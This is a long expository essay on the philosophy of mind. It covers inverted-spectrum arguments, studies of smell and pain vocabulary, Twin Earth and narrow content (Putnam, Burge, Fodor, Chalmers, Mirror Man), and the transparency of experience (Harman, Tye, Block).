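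Ellis (2010) argues in *Phenomenal character, phenomenal concepts, and externalism* that recent work on phenomenal concepts makes it untenable to combine internalism about phenomenal character with externalism about content, as Speaks does, even for those who think an experience's character consists of qualia. If so, anyone who thinks that two internal duplicates can have different beliefs must also accept that one of them could have a headache and the other not. Most philosophers who hold the combined view would find that very hard to believe, and might prefer to give up externalism about content.

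### Block's argument for inexpressible contents

Wittgenstein thought some talk of swapped colours made sense. In his lecture notes, he imagined a man who announces one day that he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red. The man remarks on how cold the glowing coal looks and how warm the sky is. Wittgenstein thought we would be inclined to say that the man saw red where we saw blue.

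Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1982 that this concession leads to more than Wittgenstein wanted to accept. Suppose that Fred's colours switch on a certain day and nobody else's do. Then Fred's experiences must differ from other people's before that day, after it, or both. And if two people's experiences can differ for a while, it is hard to see why they couldn't differ permanently. Wittgenstein noticed the danger himself, and wrote that the idea of seeing red "loses its use" if we could never know that other people do not see something utterly different.

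Block (2007), in *Wittgenstein and Qualia*, calls the sudden switch innocuous and the permanent difference dangerous, and he tries to get from one to the other. Stern summarises his story, which runs roughly as follows for a woman whose reds and greens change places:

1. When she is 18, someone crosses the wires in her visual system. Tomatoes now look to her the way grass used to look, and she says so.
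2. Over the years she gets used to calling tomatoes red again, and even to thinking of them as red. She still remembers what they looked like before the change.
3. Later she develops amnesia, and by the age of 60 she remembers nothing from before her fiftieth birthday.
4. She now behaves like anyone with normal colour vision, but tomatoes still look to her the way grass did when she was 17.

At 60, the woman and her neighbour both say that tomatoes look red, and both use the words correctly. Their experiences differ, so "looks red" does not express the difference, and neither would any other colour word. Block uses "qualia" for contents of experience that natural language cannot fully capture in this way. He adds that this kind of argument does not require the inversion to be undetectable in behaviour.

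One might doubt step 2. If an experience's character depends on its role in a person's mental life, the woman's new colours may gradually turn back into the old ones as she gets used to them. At 40 she would deny this, because she remembers how tomatoes used to look and they do not look like that now. Her memory could be wrong, but anyone who says so needs a reason to distrust it. Step 3 is easier to accept. Forgetting last year's dinners does not usually change how tonight's dinner tastes, so it is hard to see why amnesia would switch her colours back.

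Stern reports John Canfield's 2009 reply to Block. Canfield thinks that Block and Wittgenstein begin with different innocuous cases. Block pictures two people looking at an object, each with a thought bubble that contains a colour, which makes it easy to suppose that the two colours have always differed. Wittgenstein's case contains only a man who says strange things about coal and the sky, and our inclination to describe him in a certain way. Canfield says that Block's premises rest on intuitions, which Wittgenstein treated as reports of what we are strongly inclined to say, not as evidence.

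Canfield also thinks that the dangerous case conflicts with the innocuous one. We understand the man who reports a sudden switch because he has always used "red" and "blue" as we do. Stern points out that if everybody's colours might have differed from everybody else's all along, we might well ask how we know what other people mean by "red" and "blue". He compares the argument to inferring that our senses might always mislead us from the fact that they sometimes do. Ma (2021), in *The Inverted Spectrum, Qualia, and Wittgenstein's Grammatical Analysis*, agrees with Canfield that Block begs the question, because Block claims to reject the picture of an inner arena and then relies on it.

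This reply works against the thought bubbles, but Block's story may not need them. Someone crosses the wires in a woman's visual system, so that tomatoes now cause the brain process that grass used to cause. Smart could accept this without believing in private objects. He would also have to assume that the same brain process brings the same experience at 60 as it did at 17, though by then nothing in her behaviour shows an inversion. Block thinks the brain is good evidence here. Canfield would reply that this is another intuition. They disagree largely about whether facts about brains can show that two people's experiences differ when nothing they say or do would.

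Even if Block is right, we can still describe the woman's experience by relating it to an earlier one. We can say that tomatoes look to her the way grass did when she was 17. Her neighbour would not learn from this what her experience is like, because he can't know how grass looked to her at 17, but he would learn that her experience of tomatoes has changed.

### Words for smells

None of this explains why people find some experiences much harder to describe than others. English speakers can call a tomato red without mentioning any other red thing, but they usually say that something smells like bananas or like roses. "Stinky" and "fragrant" mostly express whether the speaker likes the smell. In 1916 the physiologist Hans Henning declared that nobody could pick out a smell shared by several things the way we pick out the white of jasmine and milk. English speakers also struggle to name the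 source of a smell, and correctly name only about half of everyday things such as coffee, peanut butter and chocolate when they smell them.

In *Odors are expressible in language*, Majid and Burenhult (2014) suspected that this was a fact about English and related languages. They studied the Jahai, nomadic hunter-gatherers in the mountain rainforests on the border of Malaysia and Thailand. Jahai has about a dozen verbs for different kinds of smell. One of them, *pʔus*, applies to old dwellings, mushrooms and stale food. Another applies to petrol, smoke, bat droppings and some species of millipede.

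Ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar ages took part in the experiment. They scratched and sniffed cards with twelve smells, including cinnamon, turpentine, lemon, petrol and onion, and were asked in their own language what smell each one was. They also named 80 colour chips. Majid and Burenhult measured how far the speakers of each language agreed with one another, using the formula

D = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

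where N is the total number of responses to a smell or colour and n is the number of times a particular name occurred. D is the chance that two responses picked at random are the same. If all ten men give the same name, D is 1. If five say one thing and five say another, it is 40/90, or about 0.44, and if they all say different things it is 0.

The Jahai agreed about smells as much as they agreed about colours, while the Americans agreed far less about smells than about colours. The Americans took an average of 66 letters to describe a smell and 14 to describe a colour, whereas the Jahai took fewer than five for either. One American who smelled cinnamon struggled to describe it for several sentences before naming a brand of chewing gum. Jahai speakers used abstract words, which do not name a source, 99% of the time. They did this even though the smells were familiar to the Americans and unfamiliar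 to them.

The comparison with colour makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because the Jahai agreed about colours less than the Americans did, which set a lower standard for smells. The Jahai also agreed about smells more than the Americans did, and this is better evidence. However, agreement is easier when a language has a few broad words. If a language had only one word for smells, its speakers would agree perfectly, but the word wouldn't distinguish one smell from another. The Jahai verbs are much more informative than that, but someone who uses one verb for both petrol and smoke still has an easier task than someone trying to remember the word "turpentine".

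The Jahai might owe their skill to their language, their surroundings or their way of life. *Hunter-Gatherer Olfaction Is Special* (Majid and Kruspe, 2018) therefore compared two groups who speak closely related languages in the same rainforest. The Semaq Beri are traditionally hunter-gatherers, while the Semelai traditionally grew rice and collected forest products to trade. Eighteen Semaq Beri and 21 Semelai, most of them women, smelled 16 odours from marker pens that contained scent instead of ink.

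The Semaq Beri agreed about smells as much as about colours, and 86% of their descriptions of smells were abstract. The Semelai agreed much less about smells than about colours. They named a source in 56% of their descriptions of smells, as English speakers tend to do, and in another 14% they said only whether the smell was good or bad. The Semelai language also has dedicated smell words, so having the words is evidently not enough. People probably need to use them often too. The Semelai have a taboo on using smell words in the forest, whereas the Semaq Beri use theirs everywhere. The Semaq Beri also believe that a brother and sister commit a form of incest if they sit so close together that their personal odours mix.

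Majid and Kruspe conclude that a community's way of life is important, but they admit that the division into hunter-gatherers and others is crude. They also consider whether the groups might differ genetically. People vary in the genes for smell receptors. These genes affect what a person can smell, but difficulty in naming smells may depend more on how the smell and language areas of the brain connect.

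A much larger study suggests that these groups are unusual. In *Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018) collected 44,091 descriptions of colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells from 313 people in 20 languages, three of them sign languages. Languages differed greatly in what their speakers could name easily. All the Farsi speakers agreed on what to call each of the five basic tastes, for example, whereas speakers of Umpila, an Aboriginal Australian language, struggled to name them. In almost every language, people agreed little about smells. The exception was Umpila, whose speakers agreed about smells more than about anything else. Agreement about smells, measured by D, averaged 0.31 among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 among everyone else, but the Umpila were the only hunter-gatherers in the sample, so that comparison depends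 on one community. Even at 0.31, two speakers would usually describe a smell differently.

The Maniq, another group of hunter-gatherers from the same region, also have an elaborate smell vocabulary, according to research by Ewelina Wnuk and Majid reported in The Psychologist. In a later review, *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology*, Majid argues that the supposed poverty of smell language is not universal. Majid worked on all these studies, so independent replications would strengthen the evidence. Still, it seems fairly clear that Henning was wrong and that people can have smell words that name no source.

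It is less clear what this tells us about experience. *Pʔus* is a word for how mushrooms and old houses smell, much as "red" is a word for how tomatoes look. So the Jahai can name a smell that many different things share, as English speakers can name a shared colour. To describe the *experience* of smelling a mushroom, a Jahai speaker would presumably still mention the quality of the mushroom, just as we talk about an experience of red. And if two Jahai speakers' smell experiences were swapped, as Norma and Abby's colours are, they could still use the same smell word for every mushroom.

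People also learn these words from public samples. A Jahai adult can hold out a mushroom, say the word, and correct a child who later uses it for roast meat. Wittgenstein's diarist has no sample to show anyone, so a language with excellent smell words is not a counterexample to Wittgenstein.

### Words for pain

Pain is a better test because people can't sample each other's pains. In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Melzack published the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which asks patients to choose the words that best describe their pain from a list of 78 in 20 groups. Some words, such as "terrifying" and "unbearable", express distress or severity. Others describe what the pain feels like, and 24 of these can be sorted roughly as follows.

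| What the word names | Words from the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Something that could cause pain | pricking, drilling, stabbing, cutting, pinching, gnawing, crushing, wrenching, burning, stinging |
| A rhythm or movement | flickering, pulsing, throbbing, shooting |
| A quality of objects | sharp, dull, hot, heavy |
| None of these | tingling, itchy, smarting, sore, hurting, aching |

Some words could go in more than one row, since hot objects also cause pain. But a large share of the words clearly name a cause, as we would expect if people describe pains the way Smart described after-images.

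"Stabbing", however, doesn't fit his formula well. Few people who complain of a stabbing headache have ever been stabbed, so they can hardly be saying that what is going on in them is like what went on when someone stabbed them. They more likely mean that the pain is sudden, narrow and deep, as they imagine the thrust of a knife to be. If so, the word mentions a knife but describes the timing and shape of the pain. A duplicate of the patient in a world without knives could have a pain with the same timing and shape. "Burning" is different, since most people have burned themselves and can make the comparison from memory.

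The words in the last row come closest to what the diarist wanted. "Aching" doesn't specify a cause, and somebody can wake up aching without knowing why. But children learn the word in situations that other people can recognise. When their legs ache after a long walk, the parent who took them can guess how their legs feel and supply the word. So a cause can be necessary for teaching "aching" even though it isn't part of the word's meaning.

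The same would be true of a new word. Patients with a rare illness might feel that nothing on Melzack's list describes their pain, and they could agree on a name for it that mentioned no cause. Their reason for thinking they all had the same kind of pain would still be that they had the same illness.

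## Thinking about water on Twin Earth

A person in a world without knives could have the kind of pain we call stabbing, but it is less obvious that a person in a world without water could believe that water is wet. Beliefs may depend on what they are about in a way that pains do not. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about this mostly by comparing people who are alike inside but live in different surroundings.

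### Putnam's planet

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. People there speak what sounds like English, and the liquid in their lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but its chemical formula is a long and complicated one, not H2O. Putnam shortened this formula to XYZ.

Putnam then moved the story back to about 1750, some fifty years before chemists on either planet would discover what their water was made of. Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth, and we may suppose that they match exactly in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. He claimed that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applied only to H2O, and Twin Oscar's only to XYZ.

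Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, even though Oscar would have called a glass of it "water". His argument relies on how people explain such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that other things are water if they are the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, provided the glass holds what people usually call water. It can take a long time to discover whether two samples are the same liquid. So if Oscar had called XYZ "water", he would have been making a mistake that later chemists could correct. This is plausible for "water" but not for every word. For example, people call a new product "glue" even if its chemistry differs from that of older glues.

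Human bodies are mostly water, so Twin Oscar can't really be a duplicate of Oscar. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. In one, he said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two were exactly the same. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, as it does for other English speakers. If the two words were switched on Twin Earth, his duplicate there would mean beeches by "elm". Putnam concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

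Putnam's argument was about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon applied it to thoughts. If Oscar and Twin Oscar each think of a lake of XYZ, "That lake is full of water," Twin Oscar is right and Oscar is wrong. So two people can match in every internal respect and still have beliefs that are true under different conditions. In the terminology of *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan 1991), the content of their beliefs does not supervene on their internal properties, meaning that the content can differ when those properties do not.

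This does not show that all contents depend on the environment, or that the two men's experiences differ. Nor does it show that beliefs are located outside the head, which is why Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays, calls Putnam's slogan misleading. On Burge's view, meanings are in the head, but what kind of meaning each one is depends partly on things outside it. Oscar's belief would then be like sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

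### Arthritis in the thigh

In Putnam's main example, the twins have different liquids around them. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, kept the physical surroundings the same and changed only how other people use a word.

His example is a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it stiffens the joints and that his wrists hurt more than his ankles. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. When he tells his doctor, the doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

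Burge then asks us to imagine that the same man had lived in a community where doctors and dictionaries also used "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. His body has the same history from birth until he speaks to the doctor. He hears and says the same words, and he has the same pains, images and inner speech. Nobody has corrected his use of the word in either situation.

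In the last step of his argument, Burge says that the man in the imagined situation believes he has some broader kind of ailment in his thigh, which may well be true. He does not believe that he has arthritis there, because none of the words he knows means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea. So the content of his belief differs between the two situations, although everything inside him is the same.

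Burge gave similar examples about sofas and contracts. If they work, the argument applies to far more than thoughts about chemicals and trees, because people rely on others for the exact meaning of many words. A phenomenal internalist can accept all of this, since Burge stipulated that the man's pains and images are the same in both situations.

Gabriel Segal rejects both arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*. He thinks that someone who believes arthritis can occur in the thigh lacks the concept of arthritis. The man has a concept of his own, for which English has no word, and he has it in both situations. But when his doctor corrects him, the man admits that he was wrong instead of saying that he was using the word for something else, and this counts against Segal's view.

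Segal also points out that people have had concepts of things that never existed. Chemists once reasoned about phlogiston and designed experiments around it, but since phlogiston does not exist, it cannot have helped give those thoughts their content. Segal suspects that thoughts about water work the same way. His examples show that a thought can have content without an object, but when there is an object, it might still affect the content.

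### Why look for a content that duplicates share?

Many philosophers accepted these arguments but still thought that Oscar and Twin Oscar must share some belief. Both men turn on the tap when they are thirsty. It seems odd to explain one man's action by a belief about H2O and the other's by a belief about XYZ, when neither has heard of H2O or XYZ and their arms move in the same way.

Jerry Fodor turned this into an argument in 1987. People act as they do because of the contents of their beliefs and desires. A thing's causal powers must be intrinsic to it, so duplicates share them. But duplicates may differ in wide content, so wide content cannot explain their actions. They must also share a narrow content that explains what they do.

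Oscar can get H2O by turning on a tap and Twin Oscar cannot, but this doesn't make the second premise false, because the difference comes from where they are. If they swapped planets, each would get what the other used to get. Similarly, lifting a hundred kilograms on the Moon doesn't make an astronaut stronger than someone who fails to lift it on Earth. To compare their strength, we have to put them in the same place.

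Burge replied that scientists often classify things by their normal surroundings. A heart is a different organ from one that pumps waste, even if a surgeon could swap one for the other. This is true, but a surgeon who only wants to know whether the organ will pump can ignore the difference. Psychologists may likewise need wide content for only some questions. Putnam (1982) similarly said in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* that whether he would add a footnote about XYZ when translating a Twin Earth speaker would depend on why he was translating.

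Fodor had already argued in 1980 that psychologists should adopt methodological solipsism, Putnam's term for the assumption that no psychological state, properly speaking, requires the existence of anything except the person who is in it. Jealousy conflicts with this assumption, since nobody can be jealous of a rival who doesn't exist. A methodological solipsist has to redefine jealousy so that people can be jealous of their own hallucinations. Putnam thought the assumption had held psychology back for three centuries.

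Fodor defended methodological solipsism, the study of mental states without reference to their environment, as a research strategy. He believed that thinking is a kind of computation, and that a computation depends on the form of its symbols and not on what they refer to. A calculator adds 2 and 3 the same way whether the user is counting sheep or pounds. If Fodor was right, the symbol that stands for H2O in Oscar's head leads to the same further symbols, and the same movements, as the one that stands for XYZ in Twin Oscar's. Fodor also argued that a psychologist who classified thoughts by their objects would have to wait for other scientists to find out what those objects were.

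This seems to support something weaker than narrow content. If only the form of the symbols matters, psychologists could explain behaviour by form without mentioning content. *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) takes a similar view, arguing that computational states classified without regard to meaning can be central to explaining states that have meaning. Fodor wanted to keep content because ordinary explanations of behaviour mention what people believe, but by 1995 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

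Another reason to want narrow content comes from Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, a Frenchman who grows up believing that "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English by living there, and comes to believe that "London is not pretty", never realising that the two names refer to the same city. His beliefs contradict each other in their wide content, but he has not reasoned badly, and no amount of reflection would reveal his mistake. One explanation is that his two beliefs about London have different narrow contents. Robert Stalnaker agreed that we need to describe the world as it seems to Pierre, but he saw no reason to think that such a description would be narrow.

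If Oscar moves to Twin Earth and stays there, his "water" thoughts will presumably be about XYZ after enough years, but he will never notice a change. Brian Loar thought people can tell by introspection whether two of their thoughts have the same content, which would mean that the content they know about is narrow. Burge replied that Oscar can know what he is thinking now without being able to compare it with what he thought years ago.

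### How to specify it

The obvious proposal is that Oscar and Twin Oscar both think of water as the clear liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here. This description picks out H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other because "here" refers to different places. But other words in the description may have wide contents too. There could be a planet where the word "liquid" applies to very fine powders. Replacing "liquid" with a further description would introduce more words with the same problem, and it is not clear that we would ever reach words without it.

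Ned Block suggested looking instead at how a thought interacts with other thoughts. If a symbol leads people from "it is cold" and "it is wet" to a combination of the two, and from the combination back to each part, then it seems to mean "and". This works less well for "water", because we could list every inference Oscar makes about water without saying what would make his beliefs true.

Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function, a rule that assigns a wide content to each environment. Stephen White had made a similar proposal in 1982. For the belief that Oscar and Twin Oscar would both express by saying "water is wet", part of the function looks like this:

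| Environment in which the thinker learned "water" | Wide content of the belief |
|---|---|
| Earth, where the lakes contain H2O | H2O is wet |
| Twin Earth, where the lakes contain XYZ | XYZ is wet |
| A planet where some lakes contain H2O and others XYZ | Anything that is either H2O or XYZ is wet |

The narrow content is the whole table, extended to include a row for every possible environment. Oscar and Twin Oscar share all of it, but the first row gives what Oscar believes and the second gives what Twin Oscar believes. If they swapped planets, the same row would still give what each believes for a while, because his thoughts would still be about the liquid he grew up with.

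Fodor admitted that nobody can state a narrow content in English, because English sentences have wide contents. We can specify it only by listing environments and what the belief would be about in each. So even though narrow content was meant to be independent of the environment, we have to mention environments to describe it.

This need not make the content itself relational. We describe a wine glass as fragile by saying what would happen if somebody dropped it. A glass that is never dropped is still fragile, and so is any duplicate of it under the same laws of nature. Similarly, the second row of the table describes what Oscar would have believed if he had been just as he is inside but had learned the word on Twin Earth, and it is true of him even if there is no Twin Earth. Any duplicate of Oscar has the same table, so having it is an intrinsic property, although we describe it relationally.

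It is less clear that this intrinsic property is a *content*. We cannot tell from the table alone whether "the lake is full of water" is true of a lake of XYZ. We first have to choose a row, and that choice depends on the thinker's environment. Fodor noticed this difficulty himself. A sack of flour has a mass before anyone compares it with a metal cylinder, but what Oscar and Twin Oscar share seems to become a belief about something only when we add their surroundings. So on Fodor's account, they share something intrinsic that helps to determine what they think, but it may not itself be a thought.

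A modified version of the table does give truth conditions. It lists, for each environment, whether the wide content the belief would have there is true there. The shared belief that a certain beaker contains water is true if the thinker learned the word "water" from XYZ and the beaker contains XYZ, and false if he learned it from H2O and the beaker contains sulphuric acid.

Block and Stalnaker objected that this requires us to know what counts as the same belief in different environments. If the belief only has to involve the same mental symbol, we must include environments where that symbol means that dogs have fur. If it has to have the same wide content, we must exclude Twin Earth. And if it has to have the same narrow content, we are assuming what we wanted to find out.

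David Chalmers defines narrow content without starting from wide content. He treats a thought's narrow content as the way it divides scenarios, which are completely detailed ways the world might turn out to be, into those it fits and those it doesn't. To find out whether a thought fits a scenario, a thinker supposes that the scenario is actual and works out whether the thought is then true. This is different from asking what would have been true if things had gone otherwise. If the lakes turn out to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ. But since the lakes in fact contain H2O, they would not have contained water if they had been full of XYZ.

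The thought that the lakes contain water fits both the Earth scenario and the Twin Earth scenario, but the thought that water is H2O fits only the Earth scenario. Oscar and Twin Oscar divide up the scenarios in the same way. This division gives the conditions under which their thoughts are true, so it looks more like a content than Fodor's function does.

Chalmers's account also mentions environments, but only as possibilities that a thought allows or rules out. The belief that there is a peach on the counter, for example, rules out every possibility in which the counter is bare. So describing a content by listing possibilities doesn't make the content depend on the thinker's relations to any of them.

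The words that describe the scenarios could still make the specification depend on the environment. If a description contains "water", Oscar and Twin Oscar will understand it differently. Chalmers therefore allows only words that do not give rise to Twin Earth cases, plus a few like "I" and "now" that locate the thinker. Critics doubt that there are enough such words. If the list has to include words for how things look and taste, specifying what Oscar believes will depend on specifying his experiences. The method is also hard to apply to a thirsty dog, which presumably has some thought about its bowl but can't consider whether water might turn out to be XYZ.

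### Mirror Man

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne attack all these proposals together in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). In a later summary, *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they grant that it is easy to assign contents to thoughts so that duplicates always match, since we could assign the same content to every thought. An assignment is interesting only if it serves some purpose. At a minimum, a thought's content, together with the circumstances in which it occurs, should determine whether the thought is true.

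They argue that narrow content fails even this test unless the "circumstances" include some strange things. Suppose two duplicates sit in identical offices, rooms 250 and 251, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Only the first is right. If their thoughts have the same content, the circumstances must include who is thinking. Another character, Loop Lady, has an inner life that repeats forever. Her matching thoughts can be true in one cycle and false in the next, so the circumstances must also include the time. Chalmers and David Lewis had already allowed for both.

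Mirror Man is a harder case. The left half of his brain is a mirror image of the right half, and he has a thought in each half that he would express as "Kit is human". The thought in the left half is about the philosopher Kit Fine, who is standing on his left. The thought in the right half is about a wax figure of Fine on his right. Both thoughts play the same role in his mind, so they must have the same narrow content. They also have the same thinker and occur at the same time in the same world, yet the first is true and the second is false.

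Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, calls this a formidable stumbling-block for internalists. Some have tried to reject the example by suggesting that left and right may differ enough that the two halves of the brain don't really match, or that each half may be a separate thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that do not allow these answers. Another reply is to assign contents to whole people rather than to single thoughts. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's *Reply to Byrne* maintains that assigning contents to thoughts better suits the usual aims of internalists. Jackson and Stoljar (2021), in *Reflections on Mirror Man*, distinguish five ways of interpreting the case and argue that it doesn't refute internalism on any of them.

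Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that many of the arguments in Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's book fail to distinguish indexical thoughts, which involve words like "I" and "that", from other thoughts. The Mirror Man case may be an example, since their summary gives his thoughts as "That is human". If so, the case shows little about the belief that water is wet. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne accept in their reply, *Indexicality, de re belief, and narrow content* (2020), that the distinction is not prominent in their book, but they stand by their arguments.

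In his review of the book *Narrow Content*, Chalmers accepts that the argument works against Lewis's version of narrow content, but he thinks it has little to do with the boundary between a thinker and the environment. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy, with a matching person on either side, only one of whom is being observed from another galaxy. The thinker's thought that the first person is being observed is true, while the matching thought about the second is false. By the argument's reasoning, the contents of these thoughts would have to depend on something outside the galaxy. It is much more natural to say that the contents differ because the thoughts are about two different people, both inside the galaxy.

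Chalmers concludes that contents can depend on which particular things are involved, not only on what those things are like. These things may be inside the thinker. Mirror Man's first thought might be about whatever is causing *this* experience, and his second about whatever is causing *that* one. He has two experiences, so he has two contents, and neither depends on his surroundings. A duplicate's contents would involve the duplicate's experiences rather than Mirror Man's, so these contents are not narrow by the usual definition.

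If Chalmers is right, the usual inference from the duplicate test can mislead us about thoughts, because content can differ between duplicates without depending on anything outside them. For example, Oscar's thought that he is hungry is about Oscar, and Twin Oscar's is about Twin Oscar, but this difference need not come from the lakes or from how other people use words.

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call contents of this kind "quasi-narrow" and suspect that the idea is too permissive to be interesting, since almost any assignment of contents might satisfy it. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, reply that internalists claim that what people really represent depends on their internal states, not just that somebody could construct a suitable assignment. We could assign "2 + 2 = 4" to every thought, but that is not what Oscar is thinking when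 he turns on the tap. This answers the charge of triviality, although it relies on an intuitive notion of representing that externalists may understand differently. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne discuss these criticisms in *Reply to Bourget and Mendelovici* (2022).

They also have a more specific objection to contents like Chalmers's. Anyone can know without investigation that Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular. But if each occurrence of the name in that thought refers to whatever caused that occurrence, the two might refer to different people, and the thinker would have to check whether they do. Chalmers suggests that both occurrences belong to one mental name, which refers to whatever causes its occurrences in general, whereas Mirror Man has two mental names that happen to look alike.

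Chalmers then needs to explain what makes two occurrences belong to the same name. Their qualities alone can't explain it, because Mirror Man's two names have the same qualities. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne describe four identical spheres, A, B, C and D, at the corners of a square, with A joined only to B and C joined only to D. Each sphere is joined to exactly one other, so describing each sphere's place in the system would not distinguish them, but A is joined to B and not to D. Occurrences of a name could be joined in a similar way inside one person's head, and they would be joined in the same way in a duplicate of that person.

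## Seeing a tree, and moving to Inverted Earth

In his example of the man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, Burge stipulated that the man's pains and mental images stay the same while the content of his belief changes. Some philosophers think that a person's surroundings or history can make a difference to experiences too. Their argument begins with what people notice when they look at an ordinary object.

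Harman (1990), in *The intrinsic quality of experience*, imagined Eloise looking at a tree. All the colours she experiences seem to her to belong to the tree and its surroundings, and none to her experience. He asked his readers to look at a tree and try to turn their attention to their visual experience. He predicted that they would find only "features of the presented tree", including features that depend on where they are standing.

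Eloise can look at a painting of a unicorn and attend either to the unicorn or to the pattern of paint that depicts it. When she sees a tree, something in her brain presumably represents the tree as the paint represents the unicorn, but Harman, who called this "mental paint", thought that she was not aware of it.

Harman's main point was that philosophers had confused the properties of what a person experiences with the properties of the experience. The tree Eloise sees is green, leafy and perhaps ten metres tall, but her experience is none of these things. Its properties include lasting half a minute and being an experience of a tree. A philosopher who claims that her experience has a green quality has probably noticed the green of the leaves and mistakenly attributed it to the experience. Smart had made a similar point when he denied that the experience of seeing green wallpaper is green.

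Harman was defending functionalism. Klaassen explains in *On Gilbert Harman's The Intrinsic Quality of Experience* that critics had objected that intrinsic qualities shape the character of an experience, that people are directly aware of these qualities, and that no functional account can capture them. If Eloise is aware only of the green of the leaves, the critics can no longer cite direct awareness as evidence for these qualities.

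### Strong and weak transparency

The idea that we see through our experiences to their objects is older than Harman. G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that when we look inward for the sensation of blue, we find only the blue, and our awareness of it seems "diaphanous". But he added that we can make out this awareness if we look hard enough and know that there is something to look for. Philosophers still disagree about whether there is anything besides the blue to find.

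In *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism*, Tye goes further than Harman, who denied only that Eloise is aware of intrinsic features of her experience. Tye denies that she is aware of the experience or any of its features at all. He recalls standing on a beach in Santa Barbara, transfixed by the blue of the Pacific, and he thinks he was pleased by the colour of the ocean, not by a quality of his experience.

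Daniel Stoljar objects that people can obviously be aware of their own experiences. Tye replies that someone can be aware *that* something is true of a thing without being aware *of* the thing. Suppose Tye is in his kitchen, facing away from the oven, when the timer rings. He becomes aware that the muffins are cooked by being aware of the timer, without being aware of the muffins. In the same way, Eloise can know that she is having an experience of a tree by being aware of the tree.

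Tye also argues that someone who is aware of a thing must at least be able to ask "What's that?" about it. A person looking straight at a perfectly camouflaged moth cannot ask this about the moth, so by this test they are not aware of it. Eloise can ask it about a branch, but Tye thinks that when she tries to ask it about her experience, she finds only the branch again.

Bordini (2022), in *Seeing through Transparency*, compares this with several weaker claims. Amy Kind distinguishes between the view that we can attend to our experiences only by attending to their objects and the view that this is merely the easiest way to do so. Matthew Soteriou thinks people can notice some features of an experience, but only while attending to what they see. One of his examples is the boundary of the visual field. Someone looking straight ahead can notice that their view ends at the sides, although nothing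 in the room has an edge there. The boundary seems to be a feature of seeing rather than of the room.

Only the strong claim rules out awareness of mental paint. On the weaker claims, Eloise can be aware of it, but she has to look at the tree, or finds it hard not to. The strong and weaker claims are easy to confuse because, on either, anyone who tries Harman's experiment will spend most of the time looking at a tree.

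### Blur, gloom and mental paint

Suppose that Eloise takes off her glasses and the tree looks blurred. She does not think that the tree has changed, so it seems that she has noticed something about her experience. Tye answers that blurred vision leaves out information. Someone with good eyesight can see exactly where the colour starts to fade in a watercolour with soft edges, but Eloise without her glasses cannot see exactly where the edges of the leaves are. Her experience represents the tree less definitely, and from this she can tell that her eyes are to blame, much as Tye could tell that the muffins were done.

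This answer works fairly well for blur, but bodily feelings and moods are harder to fit in. Representationalists, who hold that an experience has its character because of what it represents, usually say that a pain in the foot represents damage or disturbance there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) notes that pains and itches do not obviously represent anything. It is even less obvious that moods do. A person can wake up gloomy without being gloomy about anything in particular, and then it is hard to say what the gloom represents.

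In *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia*, Brian Loar accepts that normal visual experience is transparent when we attend to it in one way, but argues that when we attend to it in another way we can directly discern qualities of the experience. One way for Eloise to try this is to set aside the question of whether there is a tree and think about what her experience would have in common with a hallucination exactly like it.

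Tye would say they share the green and the leafy shape, which the hallucination also presents, although nothing in front of Eloise has them. He admits that this is contentious, because it means people can be aware of qualities that nothing around them has. Loar's alternative also has a problem. If the quality Eloise discerns is not green, we need some idea of what it is like, and the obvious way to explain it is to mention green things.

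Ned Block used Harman's phrase "mental paint" for a view that Harman rejected. Block thinks that mental paint exists, that it gives experiences their character, and that people can be aware of it. Harman and Tye can agree that something in the brain does the representing. Two pictures of the same unicorn can differ because one is in oils and the other in watercolour, but Harman and Tye deny that two experiences could represent exactly the same things and differ in character because of their mental paint. Eloise cannot settle this by staring at a tree, since she has only her own experience to go on. Block needed cases in which what an experience represents changes while its character stays the same, or the other way round.

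### From transparency to externalism

Tye gets from transparency to representationalism in two steps, each of which he calls a plausible hypothesis. First, if the qualities Eloise finds when she introspects are not qualities of her experience, they are probably qualities her experience represents. Second, since she finds no other qualities, these probably fix the experience's phenomenal character.

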